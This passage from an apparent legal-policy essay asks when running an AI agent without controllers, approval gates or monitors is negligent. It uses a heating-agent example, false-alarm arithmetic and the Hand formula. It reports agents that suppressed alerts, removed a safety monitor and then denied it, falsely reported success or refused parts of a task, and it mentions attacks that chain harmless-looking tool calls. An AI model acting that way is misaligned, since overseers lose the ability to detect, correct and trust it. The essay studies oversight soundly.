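Even an exact rule can only check what the monitor has access to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rule-based monitoring on recorded runs of agents and found that its value depended as much on what the records contained as on what the rules could express. If the heating agent's log leaves out its emails, no rule can catch the email that gets a contractor to turn off the boiler. The monitor may also need to check several actions together. The same paper discusses a set of attacks that combine tool calls that each look harmless into a violation, and that succeed more than 90% of the time.

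A monitor that checks exact rules can still raise many false alarms, because a run can break a rule without hurting anyone. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites rule-based monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a software update makes the heating agent worse, so that one change in 1,000 is harmful instead of one in 10,000. The owner has a statistical monitor that detects 90% of harmful changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Over a year, it would produce these results:

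| | Harmful changes | Harmless changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 66 | 729 | 795 |
| No alarm | 7 | 72,198 | 72,205 |
| Total | 73 | 72,927 | 73,000 |

Only 66 of the 795 alarms are real, or about one in 12. The monitor is not a bad one, but harmless changes are so common that 1% of them far outnumber 90% of the harmful ones. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

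pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Before the update, when one change in 10,000 was harmful, fewer than one alarm in 100 would have been real. Each alarm is therefore less likely to be real when the agent is more reliable. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real after the update.

People who work in computer security have known about this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with showing that even very accurate detectors produce too many false alarms when real attacks are rare. It also reports that in one large security centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

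The workload for the apartments' caretaker is manageable. At ten minutes each, 795 alarms would take about 130 hours a year, a small fraction of the time needed to review every change. That is about two alarms a day, though someone would have to cover nights and holidays. A company with 100 such buildings would get 79,500 alarms a year, enough work for seven or eight full-time employees.

The people who check the alarms also make mistakes. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced security analysts recognise about 85% to 90% of real alerts and dismiss 70% to 80% of false ones. A caretaker with the same accuracy would wrongly dismiss seven to ten of the 66 real alarms. The monitor missed another seven harmful changes, so 14 to 17 of the 73 would go uncorrected. The caretaker would also act on roughly 150 to 220 false alarms, perhaps by turning up the heating in rooms that were already warm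 enough.

Making the monitor more sensitive might not help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the workload grows. Beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions let more of the dangerous ones through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful action among many harmless ones. The study used a simulated reviewer and only 125 actions, so a deployer cannot use it to work out how many alarms one person can handle.

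A jury deciding whether an owner took monitoring seriously needs to know how many alarms each person received, as well as how many harmful actions the monitor could detect. If an owner buys an excellent monitor but sends 200 alarms a day to one caretaker, the caretaker has too much to check carefully, just as if they had to review everything the agent did.

### How well monitors of agents perform

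Researchers have tested monitors on different kinds of failure. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, corrupted the information agents received and used an exact check of whether each tool's result had a form the tool could produce. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that report success after failing a task. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) took records of agents doing AI research, inserted commands that cheated, and asked language models to find them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked language models to judge finished work, with or without a detailed record of the steps behind it.

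| Test | Monitor | Share of failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey, corrupted information | Exact check | 46% | None in 1,825 healthy runs |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, false reports of success | Trained detector that flags 10% of runs | 72% | 50% of alarms |
| *Aligning Autoresearch*, cheating commands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 45% of flagged commands |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, flawed work | Language models without the detailed record | 98.6% | 39% of correct work |
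| *Beyond Accuracy*, flawed work | Language models with the detailed record | 100% | 60% of correct work |

The exact check never raised a false alarm but missed more than half of the corruption. The language models in *Beyond Accuracy* missed almost nothing but rejected much of the good work, in a calculation where half of the items were flawed. If the same models monitored the heating agent with the same 39% false alarm rate, they would raise about 28,000 false alarms a year. They would be more useful for checking a few important pieces of work.

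Per 1,000 items, the detailed record prevented seven misses but added 105 false alarms, so it was worth using only if a missed error was at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is an easy choice when a miss could mean $500,000 of burst pipes and a false alarm takes ten minutes of the caretaker's time, but it is much harder when a miss means that one living room is slightly cool for an evening.

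A powerful language model is not always the best monitor. When the detector of false success reports flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false reports, while the best language model caught 13% at the same flag rate. The detector was also more than 3,000 times faster. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, the best model at finding cheating commands, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheating commands caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Deployers who use a general-purpose model as a monitor should therefore test it on the failures they are worried about.

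Deployers also have to decide whether one alarm should stop the whole job. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for detecting the moment when an agent gives in and leaks information. A threshold meant to flag 5% of tool calls flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes, and only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. If every flag halted the agent, most jobs would not finish. Deployers can instead set the threshold by the share of jobs it flags, or hold only the flagged call while someone checks it.

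Detection can be fast. In Dubey's test, 215 of the 218 detections came within one step of the corruption. The software then went back to an earlier step and tried again, which raised the agents' overall success from 52% to 73%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check and restrict agents, describes a monitor for self-driving cars that gave 15.84 seconds' warning without a false alarm. But the survey found only one system, AgentSpec, with confirmed delays of milliseconds per rule.

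AI companies often monitor their own agents after the fact. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that the companies' monitors read transcripts of what the agents did, and people then examine whatever the monitors flag. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that automated monitoring of this sort covered a large majority of its staff's use of Claude Code, and that people audited a small part of that use. According to a news report on Webull, Claude agents at Anthropic refused parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

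Outsiders can't yet tell how well this monitoring works. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but later filters may discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees have independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures, which a plaintiff in a negligence case would also want: how much of their agents' activity they monitor, how many simulated attacks reach a person, how many of those the person escalates, and how long detection takes.

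### Turning an alarm into a stop

Monitoring prevents harm only if someone can respond in time. Let D be the time it takes to detect a problem, R the time until someone responds, F the time needed to fix it and H the time until the harm occurs. The response succeeds if

D + R + F < H.

Suppose the boiler is off at −10 °C and the pipes will freeze after four hours. The pipes survive if the monitor raises an alarm after ten minutes, the caretaker answers within half an hour and the building warms up in an hour, but they burst if the caretaker only reads the alarm the next morning. An irreversible bank transfer or an email that discloses a tenant's medical condition does its harm almost immediately, so only a check before the action can help. Monitoring afterwards is useful mainly for harm that builds up slowly or that the agent might repeat.

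The response requires a stop mechanism that works even when the agent does not cooperate. The report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends building this mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent cannot interfere with it. It also says that whoever controls the system the agent runs on should reverse the agent's effects when necessary, because halting the agent may not be enough. For example, if the caretaker stops the heating agent while the boiler is off, the boiler stays off, so a good stop mechanism would hand control back to an ordinary thermostat.

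The response can also vary with the danger. The Singapore report describes a framework from IBM that first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down permanently only in critical cases. Since 11 of every 12 alarms in the apartments are false, shutting everything down at every alarm would cause more trouble than it prevented.

Someone must also have the authority to use the stop. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025 said it was often unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. If the person who answers an alarm has to wake the owner for permission, they may act too late to prevent damage. The owner should decide in advance who answers an alarm at night, what that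 person may switch off without asking, and what the software does if nobody answers. Missed alarms at OpenAI in June and July 2026 made that last question more pressing.

The monitor must also be independent of the agent. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had suppressed security alerts after deciding that an instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to alerts. Another removed a safety monitor while copying code and then wrongly denied doing so, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Like a permission limit, a monitor works only if the agent cannot alter it and every relevant action reaches it, so an agent's own report is not enough.

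People can also disable a monitor by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic switched off filters meant to block help with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rated its models. The setting also switched off the logging, so there were no alarms to prompt anyone to check. These were chats rather than agents' actions, but a broken monitor in the apartments could go unnoticed for the same reason. The owner can guard against this by regularly sending the monitor a fake reading of 4 °C and checking that the caretaker's phone rings.

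### Alarms as notice

Negligence depends partly on what the defendant knew. An alarm about the frail tenant's bedroom makes it much harder for the owner to argue that nobody had reason to think this agent was endangering tenants. The alarm gives the owner what lawyers call actual notice, meaning knowledge of the danger. It makes the harm more clearly foreseeable. It also makes a precaution easier to take, because the caretaker now knows which of the 100 apartments to check.

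An alarm can be false, however. If one alarm in 12 is real, each alarm means there is about an 8% chance that something is wrong, which justifies a phone call or a visit but perhaps not replacing the agent. A fifth alarm about the same bedroom would justify a stronger response. A court should judge the owner's response by what the owner could infer from the alarm at the time, and should not assume that the alarm was obviously correct because the tenant later fell ill.

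An owner cannot escape liability by leaving the alarms unread. If an employee reads an alarm as part of the job, the law will usually treat the owner as knowing what the employee learned. If nobody reads it, the owner may be able to deny actual knowledge, but will struggle to explain why a reasonable person would install a monitor and then ignore it. An owner who says there were too many alarms to read must explain why nobody adjusted the threshold or hired more staff.

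Lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada are testing how far an automated flag counts as knowledge of a threat. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for talk of gun violence eight months earlier, according to complaints described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The plaintiffs say that employees who reviewed the account judged the threat credible and recommended contacting the police. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege the company's leaders vetoed the recommendation and only closed the account. She later opened another account.

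OpenAI disputes this account of its internal decisions and says the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. In November it asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). It argues, among other things, that it had no duty to warn anyone. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI says it should not have to meet the same standard, according to Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026).

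If that argument succeeds, knowing about a danger will not by itself create a duty to prevent it. But this would help the owner of the apartments very little. OpenAI's argument concerns violence by a user, and courts are often reluctant to make one person responsible for another's crimes. The owner created the risk by putting the heating agent to work and giving it control of the tenants' rooms, so a duty of care will usually exist already. The alarm is then relevant to whether the owner breached that duty, because it affects what a reasonable owner would have done next.

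### The incentive not to look

The Tumbler Ridge case also shows why a company might prefer not to monitor, since the records it keeps can become evidence against it. On 3 December 2026 the judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations with only narrow redactions (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The owner of the apartments would create 795 alarm records a year, and a tenant's lawyer would need only one that the caretaker handled badly. The law therefore seems to punish the more careful owner, because an owner with no monitor would create no such records.

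The law also treats people as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive notice. A shopkeeper who never checks the floor can still be liable when a customer slips on a spill that has been there for hours, because a reasonable shopkeeper would have found it. Similarly, if a reasonable owner would have monitored the heating agent, a court can treat an owner who did not as knowing what monitoring would have revealed.

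This reply works well for the frail tenant's bedroom, because it was cold every night, the controller was already measuring the temperature, and checking the readings would have taken almost no effort. It works less well for a single odd change that even a good monitor might have missed. Constructive notice also covers only what reasonable care required, so an owner who installs an unusually sensitive monitor may still learn things that a less curious owner could miss without being negligent. And an injured tenant has to prove what a monitor would have revealed, which is difficult without records.

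Owners therefore still have some incentive not to monitor, but monitoring also prevents injuries that would lead to claims. A monitor and a caretaker as good as the security analysts would cut the number of harmful changes that go uncorrected each year from as many as 73 to between 14 and 17, provided the caretaker gets to the rest in time. Records showing that somebody checked each alarm promptly would also give the owner evidence of care. The owners who gain most from having no monitor are those who would have ignored its alarms, and constructive notice exists partly to deny them that advantage.

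## Judging whether a missing control was unreasonable

An owner who runs the heating agent without a controller, approval gate or monitor is not necessarily negligent, even though many engineers would recommend those precautions. A court has to compare what each precaution would have cost with the harm a reasonable person would have expected it to prevent, and some useful precautions cost more than the law requires anyone to spend.

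### The Hand formula

The best-known American test comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a crowded Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. A tug's crew adjusted the *Anna C*'s ropes, and soon all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

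The barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking under the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), an opinion that Judge Learned Hand wrote for the federal appeals court in New York. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

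B < PL,

that is, if the precaution costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. (The copy of the opinion on the legal website Justia prints the sign backwards, although Hand's words are clear.)

Hand applied the test narrowly. The harbour was busy with wartime traffic and the January days were short, so somebody was likely to handle the ropes carelessly. But he also wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and did not decide whether a bargee had to stay at night. A precaution can therefore be necessary at one time and excessive at another. The owner of the apartments, for example, may need a caretaker on call during a hard frost but not in July.

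### Applying the formula to the heating

Suppose that the controller costs $5,000 a year. It cuts the worst damage from a bad temperature setting from $500,000 to about $10,000, so it prevents up to $490,000 of loss. If the chance of such a setting is 2% a year, the expected saving is

0.02 × $490,000 = $9,800.

The expected saving is almost twice the cost, so leaving the controller out would be unreasonable. The break-even probability is $5,000 / $490,000, or about 1.02%. Below that, the controller costs more than it is expected to save.

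Reviewing every temperature change would take about 2,430 hours a year, which at $40 an hour costs about $97,000. With the controller in place, the remaining loss is at most $10,000, and 2% of that is an expected loss of at most $200. Without the controller, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Both expected losses are far below the cost of full review, so a tenant could not reasonably demand it in either case.

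The formula has to be applied to each precaution separately, given those already in place. Otherwise an owner could defend having no controls by showing that the full set would be too expensive. The table adds the approval gate for boiler shut-offs. Checking 104 requests a year takes about three and a half hours, or $140 of the caretaker's time, and the software is assumed to cost another $1,000.

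| Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented per accident | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | $5,000 | $490,000 | 1.02% |
| Approval gate for boiler shut-offs | $1,140 | $500,000 | 0.23% |
| Review of every change, with the controller in place | $97,000 | $10,000 | None, since it would take almost ten such accidents a year |

The figure for the gate assumes the caretaker catches every dangerous request. If the caretaker catches half of them, the break-even probability doubles to 0.46%, which is still less than one accident in 200 years. A gate can therefore be worth having even if the caretaker misses many dangerous requests, provided the gate is cheap and the loss is large.

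The burden of a precaution includes the useful work it prevents. If the controller stops the agent from letting empty apartments cool below 16 °C, and this wastes $3,000 of fuel a year, the burden rises to $8,000 and the break-even probability to 1.63%. At a probability of 2%, the controller is still worth its cost, but by a smaller margin. For some agents, lost usefulness decides whether omitting a control was reasonable. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents limited to read-only access lost most of their usefulness, so a deployer could often justify refusing that limit. That would not justify refusing a narrower limit that still lets the agent do its job.

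But the owner keeps the fuel savings, while the tenants bear most of the risk. The formula gives a dollar the same weight whoever loses it, so it lets the owner save $8,000 by exposing the tenants to $7,000 of expected damage. Someone who thinks people should not profit by putting strangers at risk will find this hard to accept. However, the owner would still have to pay for the damage under strict liability, which is a reason to consider that rule rather than pretend the owner was careless.

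The $10,000 also leaves out injuries to people. Suppose a court would award $200,000 if the frail tenant's cold bedroom led to a serious illness. Checking the monitor's 795 alarms takes about 130 hours and costs $5,300 a year, so preventing such an illness would alone justify the monitor only if it lowered the yearly chance by at least 2.65 percentage points. Setting a minimum of 18 °C in that bedroom might cost $100 in fuel and would break even if it lowered that chance by 0.05 points. An owner who shows that the monitor was too expensive may therefore still lose if the tenant's lawyer can point to a cheaper precaution.

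### Estimating an unknown probability

All these results depend on P, the probability that this agent will choose a disastrous temperature. The owner can look up the price of a controller and ask an insurer about burst pipes, but nobody can look up P, because the agent is unpredictable.

The owner can still build an estimate from smaller questions that have better evidence:

1. The agent makes 200 changes a day. With ten days of hard frost a year, it makes 2,000 changes when a mistake could freeze the pipes.
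2. It gets about one change in 10,000 wrong, so it makes 0.2 mistakes a year on those days.
3. If one mistake in ten is large enough to freeze the pipes, dangerous mistakes happen 0.02 times a year, or about once in 50 years.

A figure like 2% could come from these steps. The third step is the weakest, and the second assumes that the agent is as reliable in a frost as on an ordinary day, although it may make more mistakes in unusual weather. The owner should revise the estimate when the agent's error rate changes. If an update raises the rate to one in 1,000, the expected saving from the controller rises from $9,800 to about $98,000 a year, and the owner can no longer justify going without one, even if that was defensible before the update.

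If the plausible probabilities run from 2% to 10%, the controller is worth its cost at every value, so the owner can decide without a more precise estimate. The decision is harder when the range includes values on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose one expert says 0.5%, another says 5%, and the owner has no reason to trust either more. The average is 2.75%, which gives an expected saving of about $13,500, so the owner should install the controller. Not knowing which expert is right does not reduce the expected loss. Ignorance of the probability is therefore a poor defence unless the precaution would have been too expensive even at the higher estimates.

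Hindsight can distort these estimates. Suppose instead that the experts say 0.2% and 1.2%. The average is 0.7%, below the break-even point, so the owner reasonably does without the controller. The pipes then burst in the first year. A burst is six times as likely if the second expert is right, so a juror who knows about the accident should now put the probability at about 1.06%, just above the break-even point. The juror's reasoning is correct, but the owner should be judged on the 0.7% estimate because the decision had to be made before the accident. American courts give defendants some protection from hindsight by generally excluding evidence that they added the precaution afterwards, if the plaintiff offers it to prove negligence. An owner who restores the heating after the accident and keeps running the agent without a controller has to be judged on the higher figure.

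Accident records are a better guide than experts' impressions, but showing that an accident is rare takes many years of safe operation. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of no accident in n building-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten accident-free years in one building are still consistent with a yearly probability as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a probability of 1.02% takes about 293 accident-free building-years. No single owner will ever have that many, but a developer with 300 customers could have them in a year. All 300 buildings would have to go through a real frost, and the agent would have to stay much the same, because a record from a mild winter or an earlier model is weak evidence.

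Developers are therefore in a better position than most deployers to estimate P, and they may have to share what they know. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published proposals in October 2026 that include disclosing major AI failures. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports that a new US government task force also told AI companies that month to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. Incident reports would help courts see which types of harm occur, but to calculate a rate, courts would also need to know how many agents ran without an incident and for how long.

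When the owner can't estimate P even roughly, they can reason from the worst case. With the controller in place, a bad setting can cost at most $10,000, so reviewing every change is too expensive for almost any value of P. But one bad boiler shut-off could cost $500,000, and the gate is so cheap that even a very small risk justifies it.

This method works only because somebody has limited the harm or the precaution costs little. If courts considered only the size of the harm, almost any expense would seem justified for an agent that might conceivably cause a catastrophe. The only reasonable choice would then be not to use the agent. A plaintiff who relies on the worst case should at least have to explain how the agent could have caused it with the access it had.

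### Common practice as evidence

Jurors rarely work through this algebra. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and they can answer by looking at what others in the same business do. A common precaution is probably affordable and effective, and if nobody takes a precaution, there may be a good reason.

A control may also be missing for a bad reason, as another of Hand's opinions shows. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of a weather forecast sent by radio. The two tugs' captains had brought their own radios, but these were not working, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them. Only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had followed the usual practice.

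The tug owner lost. The Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) accepts that reasonable care is usually what most people do, but holds that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must make the final decision about what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap, reliable if maintained, and gave warnings that the tugs could get in no other way. Judge Learned Hand also noted that a tug towing a long line of heavy barges cannot manoeuvre well, so it needs more warning than other vessels.

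The principle went further than the facts required, because there was no settled custom against radios. Some tugs had them and others did not, and Hand wrote that the court could therefore just say that the more careful owners were right. The claim also concerned whether the tugs were fit for sea, although courts have since relied on the case in ordinary negligence claims.

Other courts have followed the Second Circuit. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though their profession did not routinely test people of that age. Few courts have gone so far in medical cases, and judges need a good reason to decide that an entire trade has been careless. For agents, as in the radio case, a court would have much stronger reason to find a missing control unreasonable if the control was cheap, reliable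 and already in use elsewhere than if it existed only in a research paper.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, makes a similar distinction. Someone who builds AI systems, even an unpaid hobbyist, cannot plead ignorance of a common technique, but need not adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. On this view, a developer would need a strong justification for giving a coding agent unrestricted access to a computer, because operating systems have offered ways to isolate programs for years. The developer probably would not have to justify leaving out Progent's solver-checked rules.

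Choi also considers holding AI developers to customary care, the standard that courts usually apply to doctors and lawyers. Under it, courts judge whether the defendant followed a recognised practice in the profession, and people who follow a minority school of thought are protected. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI better than ordinary reasonable care, because methods are changing quickly and experts disagree. A developer that relied on a reviewer model instead of human approval could then defend itself by showing that a respectable group of developers did the same.

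The argument for this standard is weaker when the injured person is a stranger. Unlike patients, who choose their doctors and can ask about the treatment, the tenants never chose the agent's developer. AI developers also compete to offer agents that interrupt people less, so their customs may reflect what customers will tolerate more than what keeps other people safe. The standard would also do little to help the owner of the apartments, who is not an AI professional and would have to show ordinary reasonable care.

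### What developers provide

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence of current practice. It covers the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The agents include chat assistants that can use tools, browser agents and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

| Control | Agents with documentation of it, out of 30 |
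|---|---|
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Built-in limits on tools and permissions | 8 |
| Confirmation before sensitive steps | 3 command-line agents, for file edits and commands, and 4 browser agents, for steps such as logging in and paying |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

A plaintiff could use these figures much as the cargo owners used the radios. Stop controls were common enough that a developer would need to explain leaving them out, and four agents that ran autonomously had no documented way to stop them. Sandboxes were less common, but nine well-known products had them, so a developer could hardly claim they were impractical for all agents. A defendant would answer that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented sandbox, and that their developers included some of the largest companies in the industry.

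Neither side should rely too heavily on the totals, because the index records what developers publish, and a company may use a control without describing it. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and they found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on the draft. A plaintiff could require the defendant to produce internal records, which would show whether its product had a sandbox but not how many competitors' products did.

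The index also covers general-purpose products, which do not all need the same controls. An agent that can only change records inside one company's sales software may not need a virtual machine. The index contains little evidence about deployers, who may switch off the developer's controls or add their own. A lawyer would need evidence from building managers to establish a custom among people who run heating agents.

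Default settings matter because many users never change them. Staufer and colleagues report that actions on HubSpot's platform for business agents require approval unless the person building the agent decides otherwise, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. ChatGPT Agent asked before completing a purchase and worked in a virtual browser and a sandboxed terminal. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, worked on its own once a user had given it a task.

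Developers have since moved further away from asking a person each time. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites Google's documentation for its command-line agent, which describes subordinate agents that use tools without individual confirmation, and OpenAI's, which allows fully autonomous execution as one of several approval settings. Claude Code also switched to a reviewer model by default in August 2026. A plaintiff who claims that every competent developer asks a person before each command would now be wrong. But less frequent approval doesn't show that developers consider every control unnecessary, because Anthropic and Cursor reduced interruptions partly by adding sandboxes.

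Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts use an agent's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, treating it as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. This is useful as long as the court also finds out who chose each part. If the developer supplied a gate and the owner removed it, the missing gate is evidence against the owner. If the gate was off by default and the instructions mentioned it only on page 90, much of the blame belongs to the developer.

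The Hand formula gives a further reason to look at defaults. Suppose the heating agent's developer has 1,000 customers and could build temperature limits into the product for $200,000 a year. The cost per building would then be $200 instead of $5,000, and the break-even probability would fall from 1.02% to about 0.04%. So a control too expensive for each owner to add may be one the developer should have included.

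### Statements by Microsoft

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must accept attempts to interrupt them, correct them or shut them down. They must use only the access a task requires, must not try to widen it or hide their actions from auditors, and must stop when their authorisation expires. Companies that use the models can customise them but cannot override these requirements. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that any violation would count as a failure, even if the model completed its task.

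The draft is weak evidence of custom because Microsoft had not trained any current model on it and planned to use a revised version from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company calls the code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives cannot guarantee how a model will behave. The code mostly describes what a model should do when it has access, so a deployer who cited it as their only safeguard would be relying on the agent's good behaviour.

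Nadella's proposals in October were closer to the controls that a court would look for. In a public letter, he told companies to treat a powerful model as a possible insider threat, assume that someone has compromised it and contain it from the start. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* reports that companies should decide for themselves what an agent can access and when it needs human approval, and enforce those decisions outside the model. The letter also recommends tamper-proof records that people can read, according to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*.

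The letter is better evidence of what people knew than of what reasonable care required. One executive's advice does not set the standard of care, and Microsoft sells security products to the companies it was advising. But a large business that gave an agent access to its payment system in November 2026 could not easily claim that nobody in the industry had recommended a way to stop it. The letter would carry less weight against the owner of 100 apartments, who may not follow technology news but would be expected to read the agent's instructions.

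A company's own policies can also count against it. Och, in *Negligence & AI*, expects courts to work out reasonable care from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. Plaintiffs may then treat a company's ambitious policy as a standard it set for itself and failed to meet. If the owner's policy requires a person to approve all work on the boiler, but the owner switched off the approval gate during a busy week, the policy shows that the owner understood the danger and thought the gate was practical.

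This could discourage companies from writing policies, much as alarm records could discourage them from monitoring. Och advises companies to write realistic policies and follow them. Courts can help by distinguishing precautions a company thought necessary from those it adopted as extras. A company that promises to check every alarm within five minutes and takes eight has broken its own rule, but may still have been more careful than the law requires.

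### What official texts require or recommend

Governments have begun to describe the controls they expect, but few of their texts bind anyone yet.

| Text | Binding or advisory | Whom it covers | What it says about controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Providers of high-risk AI systems | People must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it safely |
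| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding, from the same dates | Organisations that deploy high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent people with authority, monitor the system, keep logs and suspend use if it becomes dangerous |
| Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) | Advisory | Organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them | Limit agents' access in advance, require human approval at important points, then test and monitor |
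| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology (2025), from cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and other countries | Advisory | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Keep people involved in decisions and provide a safe fallback if the AI fails |
| NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) | Advisory | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Identify, measure and manage risks, with no fixed thresholds |

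The EU duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them. A deployer whose agent hurts someone in December 2026 has therefore not broken Article 26, although a lawyer could still cite the article to show which precautions legislators considered feasible.

Coverage is a separate problem. The Act lists AI safety components in the supply of heating as high-risk, but under the category of critical infrastructure. That category might include a district heating company, but probably not the owner of one block of apartments. An agent that adjusts insulin pumps would more likely come under the later date, because the law already regulates medical devices as products.

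Neither article requires a sandbox or human approval of each action. Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It also requires that the people in charge be able to stop the system in a safe state, which for the heating agent would mean leaving an ordinary thermostat in control. Article 26 is closer to what a negligence court would ask a deployer, since it covers the overseer's competence, training and authority.

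Singapore's framework is the closest match to the controls in this dispute because it was written for agents. It recommends deciding in advance what an agent may access and identifying when a person must approve, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people may approve too readily, so an organisation should check whether their oversight works. But the framework is voluntary even in Singapore, and an American court would treat it as one piece of expert opinion.

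The cybersecurity agencies' guidance is the closest match to the heating system because it covers operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and boilers. The agencies addressed infrastructure operators, so the apartment owner could say the guidance didn't apply to them. A tenant could reply that frozen pipes are just as foreseeable in a small building and that a fallback thermostat costs very little. The formula supports the tenant here, even if the guidance was written for others.

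The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers the least specific guidance. Choi observes that its framework lists broad principles, such as safety and fairness, but leaves measurements and thresholds to human judgement, and that NIST acknowledges experts disagree on how to measure these principles. NIST also runs an initiative on standards for agents. Microsoft (2026) said in a press release of 17 November that it would expand its part in that initiative and join more than 40 other organisations in developing open standards, so courts may have more precise standards to consult in a few years.

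*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that courts generally treat failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance helps a defendant less. Unless a legislature has decided otherwise, courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), a federal appeals court repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle whether someone was negligent.

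This asymmetry makes sense for agents because an owner could satisfy a checklist by naming the caretaker as overseer, installing a stop button and switching on a log, but the building is hardly safer if the caretaker has never used the button. As with approval gates, a court should ask for evidence that the control worked, such as a test of the button in autumn.

A deployer may also have a good reason to depart from a checklist. If an agent only reads the weather forecast and suggests temperatures to the caretaker, requiring approval for each forecast would add work without protecting anyone. The owner should be able to make this argument in court, preferably with a note written before the accident that explains what the agent could reach, what burden the missing control would have imposed and why the owner left it out.

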